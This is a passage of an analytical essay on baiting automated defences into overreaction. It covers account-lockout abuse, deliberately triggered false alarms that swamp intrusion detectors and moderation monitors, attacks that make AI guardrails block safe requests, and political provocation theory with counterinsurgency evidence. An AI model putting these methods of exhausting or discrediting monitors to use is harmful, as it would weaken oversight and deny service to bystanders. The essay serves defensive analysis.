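# Provoking Automated Defences into Harmful Overreaction

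## What it means to provoke an automated defence

An automated defence is a system that acts on its own against whatever it classes as a threat. It may block a login, refuse a request, remove a post, report a user or, in military use, open fire. Provocation, or baiting, is an act meant to draw a response that harms the responder more than the act itself does. Anyone who can predict what sets off an automated defence can provoke it, and its response then causes the damage.

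Account lockout is the simplest case. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords in a row. *Testing for DoS Locking Customer Accounts*, an archived guide from the web security non-profit OWASP, gives a range of three to five. The lock stops a thief from guessing passwords until one works. But a stranger who knows only the username can keep the owner out by entering five wrong passwords, and doing so again whenever the lock expires, because the site then refuses even the right password.

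MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example from the auction site eBay, which displayed the username of the highest bidder. In the final minutes of an auction, a rival could try to log in as that bidder three times, which caused eBay to lock the bidder's account temporarily. The rival could then place a higher bid, and the locked-out bidder could not respond. The seller presumably lost money, since the locked-out bidder might have offered more.

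The rival is the provoker, the party that sets off the response on purpose. eBay is the deployer, the organisation (in other cases a state) that runs the defence and is responsible for what it does. The locked-out bidder is a bystander, anyone harmed by the response who did not carry out the provocation. The three wrong passwords are the trigger, the input that satisfies the defence's rule for responding. "Three failures, then lock" is the response rule, the fixed mapping from what a defence detects to what it does. The precision of a response is the share of its damage that falls on the provoker, which is zero in the eBay case.

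Deployers sometimes change such rules. ARIN, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, used to lock accounts after five failed attempts. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), submitted to ARIN anonymously, described this as an opening for a "fairly trivial denial of service attack", which keeps legitimate users from using a system. It also mentioned needless calls to customer service, which are a burden on the deployer. ARIN accepted that the rule sometimes shut out legitimate users, though it did not report that anyone had exploited it. By June 2021 it had introduced a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) and waiting times that lengthen with each failure. This is a graduated response, which starts small and reversible and grows only as evidence accumulates.

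NIST, the US standards agency whose earlier guidelines ARIN followed, now allows no more than 100 consecutive failed login attempts and acknowledges that an attacker may use this limit to lock out the account's owner. The limit is a compromise, since 100 guesses at a six-digit code give an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a lower limit would force more owners to recover their accounts.

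### The five steps

*CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's companion catalogue of attack patterns, breaks the lockout attack into steps. Adding the aftermath brings the total to five, and each step depends on a condition that a deployer might be able to remove.

1. The provoker learns the response rule. The rule has to be discoverable, and it has to stay the same long enough to be of use. For a lockout the provoker can read the site's documentation, or open an account and fail to log in until it locks. OWASP adds that applications often warn users who are close to the limit.

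2. The provoker produces the trigger. This has to be within the provoker's means and cheap compared with the damage. A lockout requires a valid username, and sites leak these in several ways: an error message that differs between real and invented names, a sign-up page that rejects a name already in use, a password-reset form that reacts only to existing accounts. MITRE rates the skill required as low, with no programming or computer knowledge necessary.

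3. The system detects the trigger and responds. It has to do so without any check that would separate the provoker from the victim. If the rule counts failures by username alone, five wrong passwords from another continent weigh the same as five from the owner's own laptop. Hence MITRE's advice to take the network address into account as well.

4. The response harms someone. The harm has to land on a bystander or on the deployer, because a response with perfect precision would hurt only the provoker. Timing matters a great deal here. A ten-minute lockout is a nuisance on most days and decides the matter at the end of an auction.

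5. An audience assigns blame. The audience may be customers, journalists, voters or a court. Blame drifts towards the deployer when the audience can see the response and cannot see the trigger. The locked-out bidder sees eBay refusing a correct password; the failed logins are in a server log.

Some attacks do not need the last step. The rival bidder, for example, has won once the auction closes and would prefer that nobody investigated.

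### Provocation and evasion

Every defence that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless can make two kinds of error. A false negative is an attack that the defence treats as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless input that it treats as an attack. Evasion exploits false negatives by disguising something harmful so that it gets through, while provocation with a fake trigger exploits false positives.

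*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses this contrast to classify attacks on systems that learn from data. Integrity attacks let hostile input in through false negatives, while availability attacks deny service, usually through false positives. For example, a virus author wants the virus to pass the filter, while an unscrupulous merchant wants the filter to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and turn them away. The same distinction appears in research on AI guardrails, the filters and trained habits that make an AI system refuse or block content judged unsafe. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) contrasts its attack, which makes guardrails block safe requests, with the much better known "jailbreaks" that get unsafe requests past them.

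Baiting fits awkwardly into NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system. It classes evasion separately, as an integrity violation, and defines it by method, as modifying an input so that the model misclassifies it. Altering a harmless picture to set off a filter therefore counts as evasion because of the method used, but its effect is an availability breakdown.

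Defenders have long paid less attention to alarms that attackers trigger on purpose. *Fun with Packets*, a text on overloading intrusion detection systems (programs that watch a network for signs of attack), says that "Triggering an alarm purposefully is not something the designers think about much". Designers did worry about false alarms, but only those that arise in normal traffic and that someone can filter out in time. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) reported a weakness to deliberately triggered false alarms, which they named "squealing" and thought would generalise to any intrusion detection system.

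Baiting may also have been neglected because it is often a worse option for the attacker than other methods. Barreno and colleagues found few examples of attackers denying service by fooling a learning system they had not first corrupted, and suspected that attackers had easier ways to deny service. That seems right for someone who only wants to take a website offline, since they can flood it with traffic. It is less convincing where the defence can do something to the victim that the attacker can't do directly. The rival bidder, for example, had no other obvious way to lock a competitor out of their account for ten minutes.

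Whether baiting is technically easier than evasion depends on what the defence measures. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes baiting as faking the presence of a signal and evasion as faking its absence. If the defence accepts only authenticated messages, forging one may be harder than jamming the channel to block real ones. If it relies on physical sensors such as radar or seismic detectors, producing a false signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one. Failed password attempts are among the easiest signals to fake, because entering a wrong password requires no authentication.

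### Fake triggers and real attacks

Baiting may or may not involve a detection error. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions under which automated cyber defences may act, describes an error of this kind. A defensive agent observes mass file renaming on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment) and isolates the server from the network. The renaming was an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

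The example as written is an accident, a false positive that nobody provoked. Now suppose that an intruder renames the files to bring the service down, without intending to encrypt anything. The detection error is the same, but the intruder caused it deliberately. If the intruder instead encrypts a handful of worthless files, the alarm is a true positive, and the damage comes from the excessive response, because customers lose a whole service over a few files. Political provocation usually takes this form. The attacks are real, and *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) describes their aim as inducing the enemy to respond with indiscriminate violence.

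The difference affects which remedy works. *SecODD* recommends that the agent wait for two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. This would probably prevent the accident, and it would defeat a crude fake. It would do little against the intruder who really encrypts a few files, because both signs could then be present. In that case, only a smaller or more precise response would help.

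In some cases the defence is only partly mistaken. In a lockout, the wrong passwords are unauthorised login attempts, as the rule assumes, but the stranger entering them is not trying to get in. Spoofing, which means forging the apparent source of a message or act, can also leave a defence partly mistaken. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, so that the defence blocks that computer. The defence correctly detects the intrusions but misidentifies their source.

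### Three aims

Provokers have different goals, so a measure that stops one may do nothing against another. The eBay bidder wanted to deny service to a chosen victim. OWASP points out that an attacker with a long list of usernames can also lock out a large part of a site's users by automating the entry of wrong passwords. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack that uses the automatic responses of many deployers at once. A spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, and the bounce messages and holiday replies, along with angry letters from recipients, bury the victim's real mail.

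Other provokers aim at the defence itself, hoping to blind or exhaust it so that a later attack gets through. They exhaust it mainly by overloading the people who read its alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the teams that review security alerts, reports that overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress alerts, or skim them by severity, which leaves blind spots that a capable attacker can use. The survey is about everyday overload, but an attacker could deliberately create the same conditions.

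Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested one way of doing so. In the set-up, a classifier screens posts on a website, and a detector looks for signs that someone has doctored a post to fool the classifier. Posts that the detector flags go to a human moderator. The attack adds words that set off the detector while the classifier still labels the text correctly, so the moderator receives a false alarm. Across four collections of news items and film reviews, the average accuracy of the three detectors fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and the collection. The steepest single fall was from 86.5% to 9.1%. These figures show that an attacker can produce false alarms in bulk. Rusert reasons that moderators would then distrust the detector, or that the company would abandon it, but the figures don't measure either outcome.

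A defence's response can also cut off its own monitoring. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests of defensive agents on a cyber range, a network built for practice attacks. When an agent blocked a machine, the block also stopped the monitoring software there from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer see what happened on that machine. This effect was unplanned, but an intruder who knew of it might provoke the block deliberately. The risk of provocation also depends on what a defence does when it cannot complete a check. A defence that fails open lets the item through, so an attacker can get past it by overloading it. Failing closed stops the item, which protects the system but gives an attacker a way to deny service.

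The remaining aim is to discredit the deployer by making it look careless, unfair or brutal. This attacks the deployer's legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected that it is entitled to use its power and uses it fairly. Technical authors tend to mention this only in passing. Barreno and colleagues note that users who detect failures may lose confidence in a system and abandon it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), on images altered to set off AI guardrails, warns that frustrated users may switch off the safety mechanisms. Both expectations about users are plausible.

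Discrediting a defence and exhausting it can look alike from outside, since both may end with someone turning it off, but they need different amounts of publicity. A provoker who wants to slip through a gap is better off if the failure gets no attention, whereas one who wants to discredit a site needs many angry customers and someone to publicise their complaints.

### What automation changes

Human guards can also be provoked into overreacting, but automation makes the response faster and lets a provoker reach more victims. An automated lockout takes effect before any employee has looked at the logins, so nobody can question why a customer of ten years has forgotten a password at the end of an auction. A provoker can also use a script to work through a list of usernames overnight, instead of having to fool a clerk once per victim.

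Consistency probably matters most. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input, which is useful in ordinary administration but also lets a provoker rehearse an attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, observe that feedback as slight as "Request denied" allows an attacker to map what a system accepts. An attacker who knows which learning method the system uses may need only a few well-chosen probes, while one who knows nothing about the type of rule may need a number proportional to the whole space of possible inputs. If many organisations run the same publicly available rule, the attacker can experiment on a private copy without touching the target before the attack. Barreno and colleagues make that point about intruders who want to get past a detector, but it applies equally to someone who wants to set one off.

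Probing a live system to rehearse an attack leaves traces, and a sudden cluster of inputs close to the boundary between accepted and rejected might reveal the attacker, although the 2006 paper offers this defence as speculation. Systems that keep learning also change their rules over time, so a trigger that worked in rehearsal may fail later.

Automating a defence moves much of the human judgement earlier but does not remove it. With a lockout rule, a provoker can trigger only the responses its designers built in. If the response is excessive, somebody decided months or years before that every run of five failures should trigger it, perhaps without considering who else might cause one. The deployer is still responsible for that decision. Bystanders also still react as people do. In the cyber-range experiments, for example, users turned machines back on after the defensive agent had turned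 them off.

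## How provocation works as a political strategy

Armed groups were provoking governments long before anyone automated a defence, and political scientists have studied the practice closely. A small group attacks a government, hoping that soldiers or police will strike back at the wider population. The group is the provoker, the government is the deployer's counterpart, and the civilians caught up in the reprisals are the bystanders. Unlike the eBay rival, who didn't need the bystanders' support, the group wants these civilians to come over to its side.

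### From a guerrilla manual to a theory

Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian communist, founded an armed group in 1967 to fight the country's military dictatorship and wrote a manual for urban guerrillas. In its chapter *Popular Support*, Marighella (1969) predicted that the government, faced with a sustained campaign of attacks, "has no alternative except to intensify its repression". He expected police to search houses, close off streets and arrest innocent people along with suspects, until life in the city became unbearable. The population would then stop cooperating with the authorities and blame the soldiers for the violence.

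The phrase "no alternative" implies that repression follows a rule, in which enough attacks reliably produce a crackdown. The chapter gives little support for this beyond the expectation that the police will fail to stop the guerrillas and the armed forces will have to take over police work. Marighella also wanted guerrillas to win people over by attacking the tax system and the businesses that profited from high prices, which might earn sympathy even without a crackdown.

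Provocation was one of several aims. *Objectives of the Guerrilla's Actions* (1969), another chapter of the manual, lists eight objectives, most of which concern wearing out the government's forces. Small groups striking everywhere would force the army to guard banks, embassies, oil refineries and even blood banks, so that it could not leave the cities to pursue guerrillas in the countryside. That is closer to exhausting a defence than to discrediting it. Police shot Marighella dead in November 1969, before either plan had succeeded. His organisation had collapsed by 1974, and the dictatorship lasted until 1985.

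Marighella's ideas still reached Europe. Carter (2013), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks*, reports that Andreas Baader, a leader of the West German Red Army Faction, opened a 1972 letter to the press with a quotation from Marighella. But in a 1971 treatise, the group had warned against confrontations it could only lose. A group that needs the government to overreact because it is weak can also be destroyed by a well-aimed response.

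David Fromkin turned the tactic into a general theory in "The Strategy of Terrorism", a 1975 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Smith and Thomas (1998), in *The Real Threat From Oklahoma City*, quote its central claim, that terrorism achieves its goal "not through its acts but through the response to its acts". An army blows up a bridge to destroy it, whereas Fromkin's terrorist sets off an explosion to cause fear, which is meant to push someone else into doing what the terrorist cannot do alone. He described government brutality as an "induced" response that had allowed terrorist strategies to succeed in many situations. If he was right, the government has a good deal of control over the outcome, because the plan fails whenever the government does not respond as expected.

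This is probably too broad as an account of all terrorism. Kydd and Walter treat provocation as one of five strategies. The others are attrition (wearing the enemy down by inflicting steady losses), intimidation (frightening a population into obedience), spoiling (wrecking peace talks) and outbidding (showing more resolve than a rival group). A government needs to know which one it faces, because restraint frustrates provocation but doesn't always help against attrition. They note that a government that is too scrupulous to overreact and also poor at stopping attacks may be an attractive target for attrition.

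### The audience and "middling levels of brutality"

According to Kydd and Walter, most such groups hate the regime far more than their fellow citizens do. Of the 42 organisations on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist groups in 2005, 31 wanted to replace a regime and 19 wanted to take territory from a state, with some wanting both. They are unlikely to achieve either goal while the majority is content with the status quo. Provocation is therefore aimed mostly at moderates at home, to convince them that the government is so evil that radical goals are justified.

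One example is ETA, the armed Basque separatist group in Spain. For years the Spanish government responded to ETA's attacks with repressive measures against the Basque community. The repression mobilised many Basques against the government, including people who did not condone the attacks. Provocation can therefore work even when the audience disapproves of the provoker's methods, as long as it comes to fear or resent the government more.

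Provocation works only if the government is capable of what Kydd and Walter call "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide is a bad target because its response would destroy the people the group claims to represent. A government too committed to human rights and the rule of law to punish indiscriminately is also a bad target, because no attack will draw the response the group needs. Kydd and Walter offer no scale for measuring brutality, so analysts risk calling a government "middling" only after the provocation has worked.

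The lower limit applies well to automated defences. For example, ARIN's lengthening delays give a stranger much less to exploit than its old lockout did. The upper limit applies less well because it depends on the provoker having a constituency to protect, and someone who only wants a website to fail has no such constituency.

Kydd and Walter recommend a discriminating response, one that destroys the terrorists and their immediate backers with as little harm as possible to everyone else. Such precision requires good intelligence. They criticised the United States for its slow progress after September 2001 in developing something as basic as expertise in regional languages. During the Cold War, the government had sponsored university centres to study every part of the Soviet system. They also suggest giving economic and social aid to moderates, as evidence against the claim that the government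 is malicious. Most of these measures take years, but a frightened public may want action within days.

### Why bystanders change sides

It is not obvious why an indiscriminate response should help the group that provoked it, since civilians could just as well blame that group. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson (2007) observe in *The Propaganda of the Deed* that support for an extremist faction can fall as well as rise after a campaign of violence.

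One explanation for why retaliation can increase support for extremists is that it reveals the government's character. *Rational Extremism* (Lake, 2002) assumes that moderates are willing to negotiate but do not know whether the government is. They cannot tell from tough bargaining, since a reasonable government and a ruthless one would both seek the best deal for themselves. Disproportionate retaliation is more informative, because a ruthless government is more likely to carry it out.

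Some invented numbers illustrate how far beliefs might move. Suppose moderates think there is a 30% chance that their government is ruthless. They expect a ruthless government to answer an attack indiscriminately 80% of the time, and a reasonable one 20% of the time. The chance that the government is ruthless and responds indiscriminately is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that it is reasonable and responds indiscriminately is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If moderates see an indiscriminate response, their estimate that the government is ruthless should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If they see restraint, it should fall to about 10%. This fits Lake's view that restraint can signal moderation and thwart the terrorists as much as military force does.

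Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson developed this idea. As Kydd and Walter summarise the argument, a government shows that it does not care about its citizens' welfare when it could have responded discriminately but chose not to. If moderates instead believe that the government has no precise option, they will expect a reasonable government to respond just as indiscriminately as a ruthless one, so their estimate in the example would stay at 30%.

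The other explanation is economic. In Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, counterterror operations can radicalise people by damaging the economy, and hardship helps extremists compete with moderates. This is presumably because people with less to lose are easier to recruit. A shopkeeper whose street the army has closed for months, for example, gives up less by joining a rebellion. A well-meaning operation can do as much of this damage as a callous one. Lake adds a simpler motive, the desire for revenge among those who have suffered.

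These explanations call for different remedies. If bystanders are judging the government's character, an open investigation or visible restraint might win them back, whereas people who have lost their livelihoods probably need compensation. Both processes could operate at once. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson conclude that attempts to mobilise support in this way can succeed but do not always.

Lake also sets out when provocation is worthwhile for the group. The issue in dispute lies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is everything the extremists want. The outcome they could expect from fighting now is q, their losses from fighting are a, and the government's losses are b. The government would concede at most q + b to avoid a fight, so this is the best deal available today. If provocation strengthens the group so much that a later fight would yield p, terrorism is worthwhile when p > q + b + a.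 With q = 0.10, b = 0.05 and a = 0.02, for example, p must exceed 0.17. Since the group's losses may be small, a modest growth in support can be enough. Lake offers this as an intuition rather than a formal model, because the group's strength depends on the government's response, which depends on what the group does.

### Carter's model of attack and response

Carter, who also tested the argument on attacks in Western Europe, models the government's decision explicitly. A group first decides whether to attack. The government sees the attack and decides whether to respond with force. If there is no attack, both sides receive 0. Otherwise the payoffs depend on four quantities:

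- c is the damage done by the attack, which counts as a gain for the group and a loss for the government.
- k is what the attack costs the group to carry out.
- π is the total human damage done by a forceful response (it has nothing to do with circles).
- α is the precision of the response, so a share α of that damage falls on group members and the remaining 1 − α on civilians.

Without a response, the group receives c − k and the government receives −c. A response harms the group by απ but also helps it by (1 − α)π, because civilian suffering works in its favour. The government gains and loses the same amounts in reverse. With a response, then, the payoffs are:

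- Group: c − k − απ + (1 − α)π
- Government: −c + απ − (1 − α)π

By the time the government decides, the attack has already happened, so c doesn't affect its choice. The government responds when απ exceeds (1 − α)π, or α > 1/2. The group anticipates this. If it expects a response, it attacks only when its total payoff is above zero, which requires α < 1/2 + (c − k)/2π.

Suppose that c − k = 2 and π = 10. The group will then tolerate a response whose precision is below 0.6. The first three rows of the table show the basic model, and the last row adds a penalty of 3 for the government if it does not respond.

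| Precision (α) | Penalty for not responding | Government's net gain from responding | Group's payoff from attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Attack and response |
| 0.7 | 0 | 4 | −2 | No attack |
| 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Attack, no response |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Attack and response |

At a precision of 0.55, the response does 5.5 units of damage to the group and 4.5 to civilians. The government gains 1 by responding. The group loses 1 from the response but keeps 1 of the 2 it gained by attacking, so the group attacks and the government responds. At 0.7, the group would lose 4 from the response, more than the 2 it gains by attacking. At 0.4, a response would hurt civilians more than the group, so the government holds back and the group keeps its full 2.

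In the first case, the group attacks in spite of the response and would have been better off without one. This is true throughout the basic model. Whatever the group gains from a response, the government loses, so a government that is free to choose never responds in a way the group would want. The basic model therefore explains why a group might accept retaliation, but not why it would bait the government into retaliating.

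That changes once the government is penalised for not responding. In an appendix, Carter analyses a version in which this penalty rises with the severity of the attack. The fixed penalty of 3 is a simpler version. At a precision of 0.4, responding still does the government 2 units of harm, but not responding now does it 3, so it responds. The group gains 2 from its attack and another 2 from the response, for a total of 4. Carter considers the key insights to be the same with and without the penalty. For baiting, however, the difference is large, because the penalty is what makes the group want the government to respond.

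The size of the penalty also limits what the group can gain, because the group's gain is the government's loss from responding, and the government will not accept a loss of more than 3. With π = 10, the government stops responding once precision falls below 0.35. Greater precision also helps, as Kydd and Walter advise. Even with the penalty, raising precision from 0.4 to 0.55 cuts the group's payoff from 4 to 1, and above 0.6 the group no longer gains from attacking.

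Both sides in the model know all the payoffs. Carter assumed this deliberately, since a government that misjudged the group could obviously fall into a trap, and the harder question is whether a well-informed one would. Other assumptions are more restrictive. The group benefits from civilian harm without limit, so the model leaves out the genocidal government that makes a bad target. The cut-off of exactly one half depends on gains and losses being proportional to the damage. The government can respond or not, but it cannot choose a smaller or more careful response.

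### Why governments take the bait

Public pressure is the most obvious reason a government may suffer for showing restraint. People who have been attacked want their government to act, but they cannot see many of the more discriminating methods, such as infiltrating cells or sharing intelligence with other countries. Kydd and Walter, drawing on earlier work by Bueno de Mesquita, suggest that elected leaders may choose more public and less discriminating measures to prove that they are doing enough. This would make democracies more susceptible to provocation. The effect of a leader's politics is less clear. Hard-line voters may demand a harsh response, but a leader with a reputation for toughness can claim more credibly that quiet methods are working.

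Pride may add to the pressure. *Coercion and Provocation*, which examines disputes between states, suggests that reputation and honour are reasons why threats and force often seem to increase a target's resolve when they should reduce it.

Blankenship (2018), in *When Do States Take the Bait?*, offers a different explanation, weak administration, and supports it with cross-national data. States with limited bureaucratic capacity have trouble monitoring and taxing their populations and gathering intelligence on suspects, so they are less able to single out the guilty and more prone to repression after an attack. Even a fairly strong state can have this problem locally. The historian Richard English, whom Carter quotes, describes British forces in Ireland between 1918 and 1921 as frustrated at their failure to convict their attackers. They turned to reprisals, which alienated many more people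 than the violent opponents they targeted.

Weak capacity alone cannot explain overreaction, though. In Carter's basic model, a government with poor precision does nothing because it can see that a response would backfire. Low capacity explains why a response is indiscriminate, but something like public pressure is needed to explain why the government responds at all. Blankenship's argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that overreaction reveals a government's motives. The states he expects to overreact are those least able to do otherwise, so a well-informed citizen should learn little about their motives from it. People whose relatives are in prison may not allow for the state's limited capacity, however, and the economic damage from overreaction does not depend on what citizens infer about motives.

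Governments may also choose a heavy response knowing that it will lose them support. Kydd and Walter acknowledge that a large military response can improve security if it eliminates a group's leaders or deters other groups, even though it radicalises some moderates. Lake describes the same trade-off, in which a larger response is more likely to succeed but loses more support. Some loss of support may be worth accepting, so a response that loses support does not prove that the government was tricked.

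Writing within months of the September 2001 attacks, Lake thought that the United States had so far avoided the disproportionate response on which al-Qaeda's strategy depended, but warned that widening the war could drive moderates towards the extremists. By 2006, after the invasion of Iraq, Kydd and Walter judged that the provocation appeared to be working. They cited a survey that found a significant fall in international trust in the United States, and a report that the invasion had given al-Qaeda's recruitment and fundraising a major boost. But they also noted that the Bush administration had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks, so it is hard to say how far al-Qaeda provoked the invasion and how far it benefited from a decision with other causes.

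Lake proposes that a government resist the pressure to overreact by binding itself in advance. A broad international coalition does this, because partners can object publicly or leave if the government goes too far. Syria had this role in the 1991 Gulf War. It disagreed with the United States on so many other issues that it would have been the first to complain if Washington had exceeded the agreed aims, and American officials worked hard to keep it in the coalition. In terms of Carter's model, a coalition adds a penalty for responding too harshly, which offsets the penalty for not responding.

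### What a fixed rule does to the choice

Carter wrote about governments, so applying the model to machines is an inference beyond the paper. A fixed automated rule acts like the penalty for restraint, because it removes the choice not to respond. Marighella exaggerated when he wrote that Brazil's generals had no alternative, but the claim would be accurate for a system bound by a lockout rule.

A fixed rule is worse than the penalty in the example. With a precision of 0.2, the government would lose 6 by responding, so even a government facing a penalty of 3 would hold back. An automated defence would respond anyway, and the provoker would gain 2 from the attack and 6 from the response. At a precision of zero, as in the eBay lockout, the provoker would gain 12.

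Fixed rules also make harmless triggers worth using. In the basic model, a group never launches an attack that would leave it worse off even without a response, because any response would only add to its losses. The penalty in Carter's appendix rises with the severity of the attack, so a government could presumably ignore a trivial one without a large penalty. An account lockout, however, is triggered regardless of severity. Three wrong passwords do no damage by themselves, so c is 0. If the rival loses 1 by entering them and gains 10 from the lockout, it comes out 9 ahead.

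The analogy is weak in several places. In Carter's model, all harm to civilians helps the group, whereas the eBay rival gained only from the other bidder's absence from one auction. Locked-out customers also don't join the attacker's side, even if they leave the site in disgust. The political theory is therefore a better guide to attackers who want to discredit a deployer than to those who only want to deny service.

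A government in the model also chooses its response after seeing the attack, whereas a deployer sets its response beforehand, with ordinary attackers such as password thieves in mind. The model has no equivalent of these thieves, and a lockout that strangers occasionally abuse may still be worth having if it stops enough of the thieves. The deployer also lacks a choice only until it changes the rule, as ARIN did.

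Finally, an automated response is weaker evidence of character than a massacre or a mass arrest, because it is not an act of wounded pride. A customer who cannot log in is unlikely to think the site is ruthless, but may well think it is careless, particularly if a more precise rule was easy to adopt and the deployer kept the old one after learning that people were abusing it.

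## What counterinsurgency evidence shows about overreaction

According to the theory of provocation, a heavy and imprecise response strengthens the armed group it targets, and the group attacked to provoke that response. Researchers have tested the claim about effects in several wars, and most of their results support it, though Russian shelling in Chechnya is an important exception. The evidence on intentions is thinner because armed groups rarely publish their plans.

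### The destruction of Liakhovo

In 1941 the elder of Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation, joined some villagers and German soldiers in robbing a partisan base. The partisans demanded their property back, and when the elder tried to hide, they caught and killed him. German headquarters sent soldiers to the village. The partisans destroyed a convoy carrying seven men, and German tanks then razed the village. Afterwards, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, and by 1944 more than 24,000 local people had joined the partisans.

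Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, uses this case to show how apparent examples of backfire can mislead. The historian Alexander Hill, whose research supplies the figures, concluded that German repression kept partisan violence down in the region until autumn 1943, when the war had visibly turned against Germany. The number of bands rose because existing bands split in half when it became too dangerous to gather in large groups.

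Single cases have other weaknesses. Each side reacts to the other, so a historian's conclusion depends on where the story starts. People who joined the rebels after a reprisal can explain why, but nobody interviews those who considered joining but were too frightened. Lyall cites a review listing at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which collective punishment led to more insurgent violence, but the length of the list doesn't help much if the cases share these weaknesses. A better test would compare Liakhovo with a similar village that the Germans left alone. The best studies look for wars in which something close to chance decided which villages suffered.

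### Bombing by score in Vietnam

The Vietnam War provides such a test, and also the closest historical parallel to a response driven by a rule. From 1967 the United States graded the security of South Vietnamese hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). American advisers at first used their own judgement. After two studies in 1968 found that their grades didn't always match conditions on the ground, the government hired a consulting firm to design something more objective. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the resulting algorithm from computer tapes and uncatalogued documents. It worked in four steps:

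1. Advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. The algorithm divided most of them among 19 topics.
2. For each topic, the algorithm began with equal probabilities for the five grades. It then updated them using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This required tables of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade.
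3. It gave an A 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, worked out the expected number of points, and rounded this to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade for military planners.

Because scores were rounded, a small change in probability could change a hamlet's grade. Suppose a hamlet has a 60% chance of being an A on a topic, a 30% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being a C. Its expected score is (0.6 × 5) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.1 × 3) = 4.5, which rounds up to an A. If one percentage point moves from A to B, the score falls to 4.49 and the hamlet gets a B. The probability tables were also rough. For one topic, the designers surveyed field officers, whose answers varied widely, then discarded the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

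Dell and Querubin explain in a shorter account of the work that planners saw only the rounded scores. Hamlets just below a threshold therefore looked less secure than almost identical hamlets just above it, and they were bombed more. In the quarter after scoring, being below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28%. During a pilot in 1969, when the computer produced scores but nobody circulated them, the thresholds did not affect bombing. The thresholds also had no immediate effect on where ground troops, naval attacks or development teams went, so air strikes are the likely cause of what happened next.

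The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of bombing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong (communist insurgents) present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
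| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |

Guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so their increase suggests that bombing brought in new recruits and did not just draw existing fighters from elsewhere. Bombing did not make nearby villages safer. The economic damage appeared weaker and slower than the loss of security, which suggests that grievances mattered more than hardship. However, Dell and Querubin consider the economic data too noisy to rule out hardship.

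Bombing also made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next security grade and made further bombing more likely. An automated defence can keep triggering itself after a single provocation if its responses worsen the measurements that trigger them.

These estimates are less exact than they look. The thresholds changed bombing by only about five points, and the table scales this up to a much larger change. For guerrilla squads, the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 5 to 49 points. The results also apply only to hamlets where the score tipped the decision. Places where planners had detailed intelligence on a valuable target would have been struck whatever their grade, so the study provides little evidence about well-informed attacks.

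The process was only partly automatic, because planners also considered the position of friendly troops and enemy movements. Hamlets that barely earned an A had about a 5% chance of a strike in a given month, compared with 10% for those that just missed it. But human checks had weakened as the air war grew. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a mission, but the military shortened this procedure so that it could allocate more missions. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence.

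Insurgents would have found it hard to manipulate the score precisely. The probability tables were secret even from the staff who collected the answers, and nobody saw the unrounded results. An insurgent could guess that more attacks would lower a hamlet's grade, but could not know how many were needed. The study is strong evidence that bombing backfired, but it does not show that anyone manipulated the algorithm.

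Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other placed small units in communities and ran development programmes. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the United States and of their own government. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, although soldiers' test scores and earlier attack levels were fairly similar on both sides.

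### House demolitions and civilian casualties

Most of the Vietnamese evidence concerns one imprecise weapon, whereas *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares targeted and untargeted uses of the same measure, house demolition. During the second Palestinian uprising, between 2000 and 2005, the Israeli army punitively demolished houses belonging to suicide attackers and others it suspected of involvement in violence. It also demolished houses as a precaution because of their location, for example near army posts or in areas from which militants had fired rockets, regardless of what the occupants had done.

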